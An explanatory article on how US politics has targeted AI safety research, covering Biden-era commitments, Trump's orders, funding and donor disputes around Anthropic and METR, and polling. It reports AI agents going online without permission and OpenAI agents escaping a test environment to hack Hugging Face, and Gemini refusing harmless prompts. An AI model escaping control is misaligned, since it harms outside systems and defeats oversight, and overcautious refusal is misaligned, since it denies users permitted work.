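# Political pressure on AI safety research and risk evaluation in the United States

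## What is being argued over, and how did AI safety become a party matter?

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. It covers problems from biased answers to the loss of human control over an AI system. AI companies do much of this work on their own products, and universities, nonprofit groups and a small federal office do most of the rest. Since 2024 the research has become a political target in the United States. Critics, many of them in the Trump administration and among congressional Republicans, call it partisan, a cover for censorship, or a way for big companies to hold back smaller ones. Defenders say the harms are real and someone must be free to measure them. Political pressure here means the use or threat of official power, public attacks or campaign money to change what a company or researcher does.

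Suppose a company tests its newest chatbot as a screener of job applications and finds that it ranks people with Black-sounding names lower. In the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), which covers a model's "effects on fairness and bias", seven AI companies promised to report such findings for their most powerful new models. Publishing the result will make the product look bad. It may also bring a charge of playing politics, because President Trump wrote in *Executive Order 14179* (2025) that the country must develop AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". One official could take the finding as proof of bias in the chatbot, while another could take the test itself as a social agenda. The order defines only "artificial intelligence", so its text does not settle which of them is right. If the company doesn't publish,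 it avoids both the bad publicity and the charge, and people outside may never learn of the flaw.

### The work and the people who do it

A risk evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. An evaluator might check whether a model can help a non-expert make a biological weapon, find and exploit holes in software, or copy itself. A common method is red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a failure before a real adversary does. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta), run these tests on their own systems. Third-party evaluators, organizations such as METR that are outside both the developer and the government, test some of the same models. The Commerce Department also has a testing center, which opened as the AI Safety Institute and has since been renamed.

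Societal impacts research studies how AI products affect users, jobs, elections and mental health. The best evidence is usually in the records of real conversations, which the company holds. Outsiders mostly work with what any customer can see. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, measured the political leanings of seven chatbots by asking each one quiz questions in a fresh chat window, three times per question. The researchers acknowledged that this could not fully capture how a chatbot behaves over a long conversation, which is one of the most common ways people use chatbots.

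After an AI system has caused an incident, investigators use logs and interviews to work out what it did and why. The company normally investigates first because it has the logs, and outside evaluators take part if the company lets them. The firm at fault is therefore often investigating itself, and outsiders have to judge how much of its account to believe.

Research independence is the freedom to choose the question, get the data, publish the result, and keep one's job or funding afterwards. Researchers can have some of these freedoms without the others. A company team can't freely choose its question if a manager lets it study how often the chatbot gets dates wrong but not whether the chatbot deepens users' depression. Researchers may lack data even when a company has published a description of its work. OpenAI has described its 500-prompt test for political bias, but the Brookings researchers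 found no way to reproduce it and little detail on how the company had developed the prompts. A legal department can hold back a finished paper until the product it criticizes is off the market. And a university researcher may choose the question, get the data and publish the paper, then lose the next grant because a member of Congress disliked the subject.

Officials' control is most direct over jobs and money. They influence the other freedoms largely through a chilling effect, in which researchers avoid a subject or soften a finding because they fear consequences, without anyone ordering them to. This effect is hard to measure because studies that were never proposed leave no record. People who argue about political pressure also tend to conflate what someone did, why they did it, and how it affected research. A dismissal is on record, but its motive is usually only alleged, and harm to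 research becomes visible only when someone can point to a project that stopped or a finding that changed.

### One word for two kinds of risk

Much of the dispute comes from the word "safety". According to the 2024 Axios article *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, the phrase "AI safety" came into use about a decade ago among researchers who feared that an advanced system would develop aims hostile to humanity, deceive its makers and end civilization. Then police, lenders and employers began using AI, and ethicists and social scientists warned about programs that misjudge people by skin color or gender. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 added a third worry, because chatbots trained on nearly the whole internet repeated its lies and hate speech. Companies responded with "guardrails", fixes added to a finished model to steer what it says.

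By 2023, "safety" covered both dangerous capabilities (weapons, cyberattack, escape from human control) and content rules (limits on what a system may say about race, elections or vaccines). The Biden administration wrote both into its documents. The White House commitments list biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattack, control of physical systems, self-replication, and "bias and discrimination" as subjects for red-teaming. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden issued on October 30, defines red-teaming in a sentence that names both misuse and "harmful or discriminatory outputs".

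Biden's drafters also defined a narrower category in the same order, the "dual-use foundation model", which leaves out bias and misinformation. It covers large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are models that make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that enable powerful cyberattacks, or that evade human oversight through deception.

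Because "AI safety" covers both content rules and weapons testing, an attack on the first also affects the second. Companies use much the same training methods to make a model refuse a request for nerve-agent instructions and to make it avoid a racial slur, so a general campaign against guardrails as censorship does not distinguish between the two uses. Staff and budgets overlap too. A single paragraph of the commitments has the companies "empowering trust and safety teams", advancing AI safety research and protecting children. When a president revokes an order that contains both kinds of provision, it removes both. There is still a fair case for the shared heading, since a tester who wants to know how a product fails has no reason to stop at the failures that both parties dislike.

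Critics of the content side of AI safety also have some evidence for distrusting companies' sense of political balance. Brookings found that mainstream chatbots, when they answered political quizzes at all, still leaned left, as earlier studies had found. The researchers called such quizzes an imperfect proxy, and Grok's results were mixed. It had moved clearly rightward on one quiz since earlier testing but came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other. Whether a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, by contrast, does not depend on the tester's party. People who defend testing for that ability still get drawn into the argument over political balance because both issues are called "AI safety".

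### From the 2023 commitments to the Paris speech

On July 21, 2023, Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce the voluntary commitments. According to the White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), independent experts would do part of the security testing before each release, and the companies would prioritize research on societal risks. The companies meant the commitments to last only until regulation covered the same issues.

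The administration tied its AI policy closely to its civil rights program. One of the October order's eight guiding principles is that AI policy must be consistent with "advancing equity and civil rights", and it cites an earlier Biden order on racial equity as something to build on. This gave opponents of the equity program a reason to oppose the AI order, whatever they thought of testing AI for bioweapons risks. On the other side, Government Technology noted that some experts thought the order did too little to regulate AI.

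The critics' best example came from Google in February 2024. Google had launched a feature that let its Gemini chatbot create images of people, and within three weeks users were sharing historically false pictures, including Nazis, U.S. Founding Fathers and nineteenth-century senators drawn as people of color. Elon Musk, who owns the social network X and the AI company xAI, was among those who called Google "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Google suspended the feature. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, admitted in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive".

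Raghavan blamed two faults, according to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. Google had tuned the system to show a wide range of people, and the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused inoffensive prompts. Google thus conceded the factual core of the complaint, that it had adjusted the model for diversity and the adjustment had produced falsehoods. Critics attributed the falsehoods to ideology, while Google, which was explaining its own mistake, attributed them to poor calibration. The second fault also matters for the other half of safety, since any guardrail, including one against weapons instructions, can block harmless requests if set too tightly.

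Musk already had another definition of safety. Axios described him as leading an effort to make the term mean removing guardrails that limit AI speech. He told a Milken Institute audience in May 2024 that an AI "should not be taught to lie", and that this included saying things that were politically incorrect. On this view, an outspoken model is safer than a censored one. The worry about runaway machines met a different, mostly nonpartisan opposition from inside the industry. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who was then a Meta executive, scoffed that nobody yet had even the hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat.

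In Congress, Republicans on a House Judiciary subcommittee were by then treating AI research as part of an older fight over social media moderation. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican on the panel, gave an insider's account in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*. In February 2024, the month of the Gemini affair, the subcommittee issued an interim report on the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that pays for much university science. The report accused the agency of giving university and nonprofit teams multi-million-dollar grants for "AI-powered censorship and propaganda tools", and of deliberately hiding its part from the press and from political scrutiny for years. The subcommittee had thus targeted particular research grants because of their subject. Its claims that the agency meant the projects for censorship and hid them on purpose, unlike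 the claim that the agency funded them, rest on its own reading of the agency's records.

The subcommittee followed up in December 2024 with a report on what it called "Censorship's Next Frontier", warning that the federal government was seeking control over AI. A paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website accuses the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, of censoring social media and says "anti-free speech bureaucrats" have now turned to AI. It urges lawmakers to remember CISA before they create any new agency for AI.

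Not all Republicans yet saw government control of AI as the next stage of censorship. In December 2024, the same month the House produced a warning to that effect, a House task force led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu released a 253-page report with 89 recommendations for governing AI (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*).

Trump took office in January 2025 and rescinded Biden's order within days. His own order, issued on January 23, set the goal of sustaining "America's global AI dominance" and directed three senior White House advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever got in the way of that goal. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the order did not name the policies it targeted. The review covered both bias rules and weapons testing, and officials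 could in principle keep one and drop the other. But the order did not instruct them to protect anything, and the word "safe" appears only in the title of Biden's revoked order. A later order extended the complaint about bias to federal purchasing, using the label "woke AI" for systems that the administration says put left-wing ideology ahead of accuracy.

On February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). An earlier summit in the series, held in Britain, had "AI safety" in its name. Vance said American AI would stay free from ideological bias and would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship". He complained about European rules that make companies police "so-called misinformation", but allowed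 that keeping predators away from children online was another matter. He also said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". This is an accusation of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to benefit itself and burden its rivals.

Vance's most widely repeated line was "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", which The Washington Times (2025) quoted along with his proposal to build power plants and chip factories instead. Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, reported that he also declined to sign the summit's final statement. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) treated the speech as a sign of a widening international rift. Supporters liked the speech for the same reason. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market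 think tank, praised his rejection of "risk-averse, speech-limiting" regulation, a phrase that combines caution about the technology and limits on speech in a single objection.

Britain soon announced that it would drop "safety" from the name of its AI institute. The following week, Axios reported that the U.S. administration had included the federal testing center in its mass firings of probationary employees, and that it was not yet clear whether this was because of the center's subject or its many new hires. The offices of the two Republican and two Democratic senators who had led the Senate's joint work on AI policy in the previous Congress all declined to comment to Axios on the firings.

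## What is the case that AI safety work is partisan or obstructive?

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused it and his earlier employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence. Over the summer, both companies had admitted that their AI agents (programs that act on a computer by themselves) had gone online without permission, and swarms of OpenAI's agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Within days of the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes two overlapping groups on the other side. "Effective accelerationists" want AI to advance as fast as possible, and the "tech right" also wants this but puts American dominance first.

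Critics of AI safety work make five claims, which they often combine: that people who policed social media have moved into AI; that companies warn of danger in order to write their own rules; that one circle of donors pays for the warnings, the tests and the news coverage; that caution will let China take the lead; and that the danger is exaggerated. A reader can accept one claim and reject the rest, since a company might, for example, profit from a warning that is true.

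### The censorship field under a new name

The Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, argues in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) that whoever decides which chatbot answers are "safe" gains power over speech, because people increasingly ask chatbots what they once looked up on social media. Some people who wrote or advised on social media rules now advise on AI, and the foundation thinks they have brought their politics with them. On this view, the "embedded evaluators" Amodei proposed in September, outside testers working inside an AI company, would have more power than any content moderator had.

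The foundation's best-documented case is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he sent Facebook's Oversight Board a set of options that lay between restoring Donald Trump's account and banning it. Facebook could hold Trump's posts for seven days, have experts review them, or require people who wanted to see rule-breaking posts to first watch instructional material and answer questions about it. Two years later OpenAI put Ovadya on a committee advising on grant applications for its Democratic Inputs to AI program. The program offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI, including how an assistant should handle public figures and disputed viewpoints. So at least one person moved from one field to the other, and his work in both concerned what people may read. The foundation says he "lobbied for censorship", which is fair if his options are compared with fully restoring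 the account but unfair if they are compared with a ban.

The foundation presents much less evidence against METR, the evaluator Anthropic favors. It notes that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research organization that gets more than half its funding from the federal government. Neither fact involves moderating speech, and Trump has led the federal government since January 2025.

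Political leanings matter more when the work itself is political. Lucas (2026), in *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, reported for the conservative Daily Signal that left-leaning organizations had given significant funding to three groups that advise Anthropic on election safeguards for its chatbot, Claude. One of the three is a center-right think tank, and another, at Vanderbilt University, has also taken center-right money. Anthropic answered that it works with experts whose affiliations and funding span the political spectrum. That is a reasonable description of the three groups, but it leaves out what advice they gave.

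David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had gone further and accused Anthropic of making "woke AI". According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, that charge prompted a long public reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). Amodei cited a Manhattan Institute study that found Claude Sonnet 3.5 less politically biased than most major competitors' models, a Stanford study in which users rated many other companies' models as more biased, and Anthropic's own test results. The Manhattan Institute finding is the most persuasive of these because the institute is a conservative think tank and Claude was accused of leaning left. Amodei was answering the charge that Claude is unusually biased, and he conceded that no company's model is balanced in every reply, so his statement does not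 resolve the wider complaint about left-leaning chatbots that Brookings discussed.

The foundation has some reason to worry about Amodei's proposal. According to the wording quoted in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, embedded evaluators would "verify safety practices and report incidents". "Safety practices" could mean keeping a model from helping with a bioweapon or keeping it from insulting a senator. A written rule limiting evaluators to dangerous capabilities would remove most of the objection, and the evaluators would lose little.

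### Warnings as a way to write the rules

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay he had first given as a speech at an AI safety conference in Berkeley. He discussed "situational awareness", a model's apparent understanding of its own circumstances, such as being tested. Clark took this as a symptom of something inside the system that people cannot fully explain or predict, and he called that "inherently very scary".

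Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", as Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. Sacks argued that Anthropic spreads fear to get laws passed that burden small startups with paperwork a rich company can handle. Anthropic had been the only major AI developer to endorse Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a California law that sets safety reporting requirements, and the governor had signed it the month before.

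Some of this case is accurate. Anthropic wants regulation, and its support makes a law easier to pass. Leicht writes in *Anthropic Against Itself* that the company lends industry support to bills that opponents would otherwise dismiss as attempts to slow AI down, and that people in Washington noticed when it hired former Biden officials. It also spent $1.1 million on lobbying in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, though it paid both Republicans and Democrats.

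Sacks's claim about startups is not true of SB 53. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts any company with annual gross revenue below $500 million. Amodei pointed this out a week after Sacks's post and added that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, so the law applied to it. Amodei also wrote that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that he would rather have one federal standard than many state laws. He said the company had hired people from both parties and had senior former Trump officials on its advisory council.

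Zeff, who had heard Clark's speech in Berkeley and thought it sincere, raised another objection to the charge of regulatory capture, that a company with a truly sophisticated plan to capture its regulator would probably not make an enemy of the federal government. Sacks himself complained that Anthropic had consistently positioned itself as a foe of the Trump administration. That complaint is consistent with his charge of regulatory capture only if Anthropic hopes to capture state regulators rather than federal ones. Rival companies had a simpler reason to be annoyed. Kirsten Martin, a dean quoted in *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings*, said that when one big company accepts regulation, it "makes everyone in the industry look selfish".

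The capture argument became much stronger in September 2026, when Amodei asked for frontier AI development to slow down. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* accuses the leading companies of racing ahead in an open market and then trying to "pull the ladder up behind them". An agreed speed limit tends to freeze the companies' ranking at the time of the agreement, whatever anyone intended. Exempting companies with low revenue wouldn't fix this, because a challenger would become subject to the limit just as it caught up.

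Writers on the left have reached the same conclusion without alleging a plot. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter that asked the government to support an international slowdown. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* warns that such a scheme could make a small circle of companies "indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules". Truthout is equally critical of the rival letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others, which called for wider use of models that anyone can download. Its argument is harder to answer than Sacks's because it doesn't depend on evidence about what Anthropic's founders secretly want.

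Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, defends regulation but grants that AI companies may overstate risks so that officials come to depend on the companies. She separates rules about process, such as registering a model and documenting its risks, from rules about what a company may produce, and argues that process rules are far less burdensome. She also wants institutes independent of the industry to do the research, so that companies no longer have the power to define the danger. Her defense applies well to SB 53 but not to a slowdown, which limits what companies may build.

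### One purse for the alarm, the tests and the press

Suspicion about who funds AI safety warnings predates the present scandal, but the suspected funder has changed. In the same week as Sacks's post, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the company's subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents) to Encode, a nonprofit that had supported SB 53. Six other nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI also received subpoenas. Kwon said their opposition raised questions about "who was funding them" and whether they had coordinated. OpenAI asked for their communications about Elon Musk, who was suing the company, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a safety group that was not subpoenaed, told Zeff that much of the safety community is also quite critical of Musk's own AI company. Many of the nonprofit leaders Zeff contacted would talk only anonymously, to protect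 their groups from retaliation. Fear of retaliation made them less willing to speak openly to a reporter, but Zeff did not report that anyone had dropped a study.

By September 2026, critics were focusing on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Crozier (2026) made the general charge in a Washington Examiner article, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Three days earlier, Bass (2026), a Substack writer, had made a more detailed argument in an X post that drew nearly five million views. According to Bass, Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, which funds METR and the Tarbell Center, a program that supports journalists who cover AI. Bass argued that these journalists alarm the public, which creates demand for evaluators and makes Anthropic's products sound powerful, and that the resulting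 rise in Anthropic's value gives the foundation more money to donate. Bass concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

Protos did not vouch for this account but reported some relevant facts. Moskovitz confirms that his Anthropic shares are in his foundation and says he gets no personal benefit from them. Bass says they are worth more than $7.7 billion. Forbes had estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which is $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion, so Bass presented an upper limit as a minimum. Bass also says Anthropic shares make up most of Good Ventures' holdings. The foundation's latest tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets but puts private companies into generic categories, so it neither confirms nor refutes this claim. "Payroll" is wrong in the ordinary sense, since METR says it refuses money from AI companies, though it does accept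 free use of their models.

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving, the grant-making organization closest to Good Ventures, and now works at Anthropic. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* reports that Karnofsky and Dario Amodei were once roommates.

Anyone reading METR's assessment of an Anthropic model should know all this, as they should know who paid for a drug trial. The usual remedies are disclosure and a second opinion from someone with different funding. Bass goes further, arguing that METR can't be trusted at all. To support that, he would need a case in which METR went easier on Anthropic than on its rivals, or in which a funder punished a harsh finding, but he argues from incentives instead. His argument also assumes that the same money buys both frightening publicity and friendly safety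 reviews, which makes sense only if frightening publicity is good for Anthropic.

A memo that circulated in the White House that month attacked the donors' philosophy, effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with money and careers. The movement's donors fund much AI safety work. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House wrote the memo. The adviser claims that effective altruists "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The memo names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the builders of the network and calls their ties to it "The Anthropic knot". It also brings up abortion, veganism, civil rights for "digital minds" and Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous fraudster, without directly tying those causes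 to Amodei.

Bankman-Fried did invest early in Anthropic, and effective altruism does take animal suffering and the far future seriously. Dario Amodei insists that he is not a member. Daniela Amodei has said of the label, "I don't identify with that terminology", a weak denial given her husband's ties to the movement. Not all the hostility comes from the right. One Democratic donor, who has money in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs are "crazy" and dangerous and that what it says about AI safety is "bullshit". Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, conceded in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that its ideas are strange enough for people to misread them. Forlini (2026) reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that others called the campaign a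 distraction from growing public concern about AI. None of the memo's material bears on whether a test result is correct, since someone who worries about animal suffering can still count how often a model breaks into a server.

The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* makes the network claim in the most detail. The student paper traced the two nonprofits that had helped organize the July letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, to effective altruist employers and funders, and it calls the campaign "premeditated". The ties it documents are evidence that like-minded people with shared funders organized quickly. But in its own timeline, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the hack on July 21 and the letter came a week later, so the campaigners were responding to an event they had not caused. The paper also reports that Anthropic ranks first among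 the contributors to Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the House AI task force. That supports a charge of buying influence but weakens a charge of partisanship.

Safety groups pay for persuasion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they have backed influencers' videos about AI risk, and it quotes one group boasting that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders are on the same side of the issue. Opponents of these groups also pay for persuasion. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including attacks on METR and on effective altruism as a "doomer cult". Posts in all nine categories spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or industry-backed political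 groups, although some had no known industry connection. Johnston chose accounts because they promoted the backlash, so his sample cannot show how much of it was spontaneous. He acknowledges that AI safety groups are well funded and deserve skepticism too.

### What $200 million in donations can show

Critics often cite campaign donations as evidence that AI safety work is partisan. The right-wing news site Breitbart reported that donors linked to Anthropic had given over $200 million, 99.8% of it to Democrats. Most of that came from an early investor, who gave $110 million, and a board member, who gave $20 million. Anthropic's employees gave $998,000, 82% of it to Democrats.

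Employees gave half of one percent of the total. If every employee who gave to a Democrat had given to a Republican instead, the headline figure would have fallen only from 99.8% to about 99.4%. The figure therefore provides almost no evidence about Anthropic's employees, let alone the smaller number who do safety research.

The $130 million from the investor and the board member shows that some very rich people with a stake in Anthropic or a seat on its board are committed Democrats. A Republican official might reasonably take that into account, but the board member's gifts seem to predate his connection with the company. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*, a similar earlier count, identifies Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who joined the board in May 2025 after giving more than $20 million. It also lists $38 million that Moskovitz gave in 2024 to a super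 PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend without limit, supporting Kamala Harris. An early investor's politics matter more to research if he also pays for evaluators, as Moskovitz's foundation does by most accounts. Even then, a donation shows what he wants from an election, and someone would still need to identify a study that it changed to show an effect on research.

Of these figures, only the 82% is about staff. Pardes and Burke, in *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, found that 15% of political donations from employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta went to Republicans in an earlier midterm cycle, probably 2022. At Anthropic, 18% went to someone other than a Democrat. The two counts cover different years and categories, but Anthropic's donors look like the rest of the industry's. The 82% excludes employees who gave nothing and doesn't separate safety researchers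 from salespeople and lawyers.

A tally by party also doesn't show why donors gave. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic's employees gave the most to Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, the Democrats who wrote New York's and California's AI safety laws. A newer tally by Transformer puts employees' gifts to AI-related political groups and candidates at $5.29 million, including $3.15 million in six gifts to Public First, a super PAC that favors AI regulation. Amodei personally gave it $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. Anthropic has put $40 million into a related group, Public First Action. Anthropic (2026) describes the group as nonpartisan and says that none of the $40 million can go toward electing a candidate. These contributions are good evidence that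 Anthropic and its staff want AI regulation, which they say openly.

By the logic of Breitbart's Anthropic tally, OpenAI's research would be Republican. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's political operation in 2025, according to Digital Journal, and Brockman also backs Leading the Future, the main super PAC opposing AI regulation. Yet Mission Local found that sixteen OpenAI employees gave $86,000 directly to Bores, whom Leading the Future had spent $6 million to defeat. Both sides of the fight over AI regulation spend heavily. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026) counted $27.9 million from tech-right committees in the 2026 midterms and $44.4 million from safety and populist ones.

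Critics would need a different kind of evidence to show that politics had distorted the research. For example, they could show that Anthropic's tests found a danger that testers with other politics looked for and could not find. The Manhattan Institute's study of chatbot bias is a check of that kind, and its results favored Anthropic.

### The race with China

The tech right argues that regulation slows American companies, that China will not slow down to match, and that the country with the best AI will gain a lasting advantage. The premise that the race is close has good support. Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which concluded this year that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". With a lead this small, even a short delay could matter. Trump proposed and then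 dropped an order that would have given the government 90 days to review new models before release. His administration now asks companies to allow 30 days voluntarily.

The same finding makes it hard to blame safety rules for the shrinking lead, because the gap closed while most American safety measures were voluntary. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* (2026) blames Anthropic anyway, arguing that the company begged for government intervention for selfish ends and that export controls were the result. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Mythos and Fable models, after the government heard that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Officials lifted the order less than three weeks later. Prospect agrees that the episode hurt the United States, since it gave other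 governments a reason to build on Chinese models, but it blames the administration. The officials behind the order had promised to keep government out of the industry's way, so Anthropic's critics have to explain why the company's warnings left them no choice but to intervene.

In October 2025, Amodei replied that selling advanced American chips to China is a far greater threat than a state law covering only the largest companies. He added that Anthropic was the only frontier company to restrict sales of its services to Chinese-controlled firms, which cost it revenue. The lost revenue is some evidence that he is sincere, though a ban on chip exports would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Jensen Huang, who leads the opposition to a slowdown, also has a commercial interest, because he runs Nvidia, which sells the chips.

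Amodei has since compared the chip sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and the journalist Derek Thompson asked Clark why private companies should build AI at all if it is like a nuclear weapon. Clark replied that AI is more like a factory that makes cars, scooters and nuclear weapons, and that society has to decide how to govern such factories. His reply concedes much of the critics' point, and an industry that makes this comparison should expect a government to claim control over it.

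The Dossier calls the proposed slowdown "unilateral disarmament". By its own account, Amodei's plan ends in international coordination that includes China, so the disarmament would be unilateral only if China refused or cheated. Critics expect China to do one or the other, and much depends on whether anyone could detect a secret training run.

The worry about losing to China is mainly about pauses and rules. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes far less time than a pause, but people cite the results when they call for one. The Stanford Review complains that a 91-page investigation of the Hugging Face hack, by METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, gave technical support to the campaign for a slowdown. People with this worry therefore have a reason to dislike the research even when it causes no delay itself.

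### Thin evidence, or advertising

Trump has called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". The investor Marc Andreessen made a fuller case in a widely read 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, arguing that fears of human extinction are overblown and that earlier waves of automation created more jobs than they destroyed. Such critics point out that the catastrophe is always a forecast, and they ask why governments should restrict a useful technology because of a forecast.

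Other skeptics don't object to regulation but think the warnings help sell the product. Lee Vinsel, a scholar at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology and demands protection from it, which makes the boasts more believable. Prospect applies the idea to Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic said was so good at finding security holes that only selected organizations could use the full version. Prospect describes such warnings as both sincere and public relations, which seems right, since a warning can promote a product and still be accurate. The organizations with access include Google and Microsoft, which have the expertise to tell whether the model finds real holes.

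In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, accuses Anthropic of marketing itself with a "veneer of safety." She says the company has worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm chatbots do now, including ordinary errors. Andreessen also doubts the doomsday warnings, but he wants fewer restrictions. Khlaaf's criticism is instead a reason to do more research on everyday harm, which is the research officials are most likely to call woke.

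The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the advertising theory in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. He points out that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their staff from talking about extinction, and that the most worried employees keep resigning so that they can speak. A company that wanted the publicity would not silence the people providing it. This is decent evidence against a coordinated campaign, but a company could still like hearing its product called powerful while hating to hear it called deadly, particularly if it is preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic is.

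Hiscott responds to the demand for proof by arguing that evidence is lacking partly because of who holds the data. Researchers mostly test models under artificial conditions, and companies have become more secretive about what they find. She quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is imperfect, because tobacco companies denied the harm while some AI companies advertise it. Her argument would also justify almost any fear if taken far enough. But she mostly asks for registration, documentation and independent study, which people who find the evidence weak should also want.

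The Hugging Face hack gave both sides firmer evidence to argue about. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it along with OpenAI, so the account doesn't rest on an AI company's boast. The hack is evidence that AI agents can escape a test environment and attack outside computers. Coxon makes the larger claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but the hack does not show that this belief is correct.

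## Do Republicans and Democrats really divide over AI safety?

Most Republican voters and most Democratic voters want more government control over AI. Republican support for AI rules is lower than Democratic support in nearly every poll, but it seldom falls below half. Support this broad is evidence against treating AI safety as a cause of the left, despite the Anthropic donations.

### The polls by party

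Five polls asked the question in different ways. In September 2025 Gallup had Americans choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slows the technology, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that in June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, asked 1,007 likely voters about a formal review of AI models before their wide release. In two 2026 surveys of about 1,300 adults each, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

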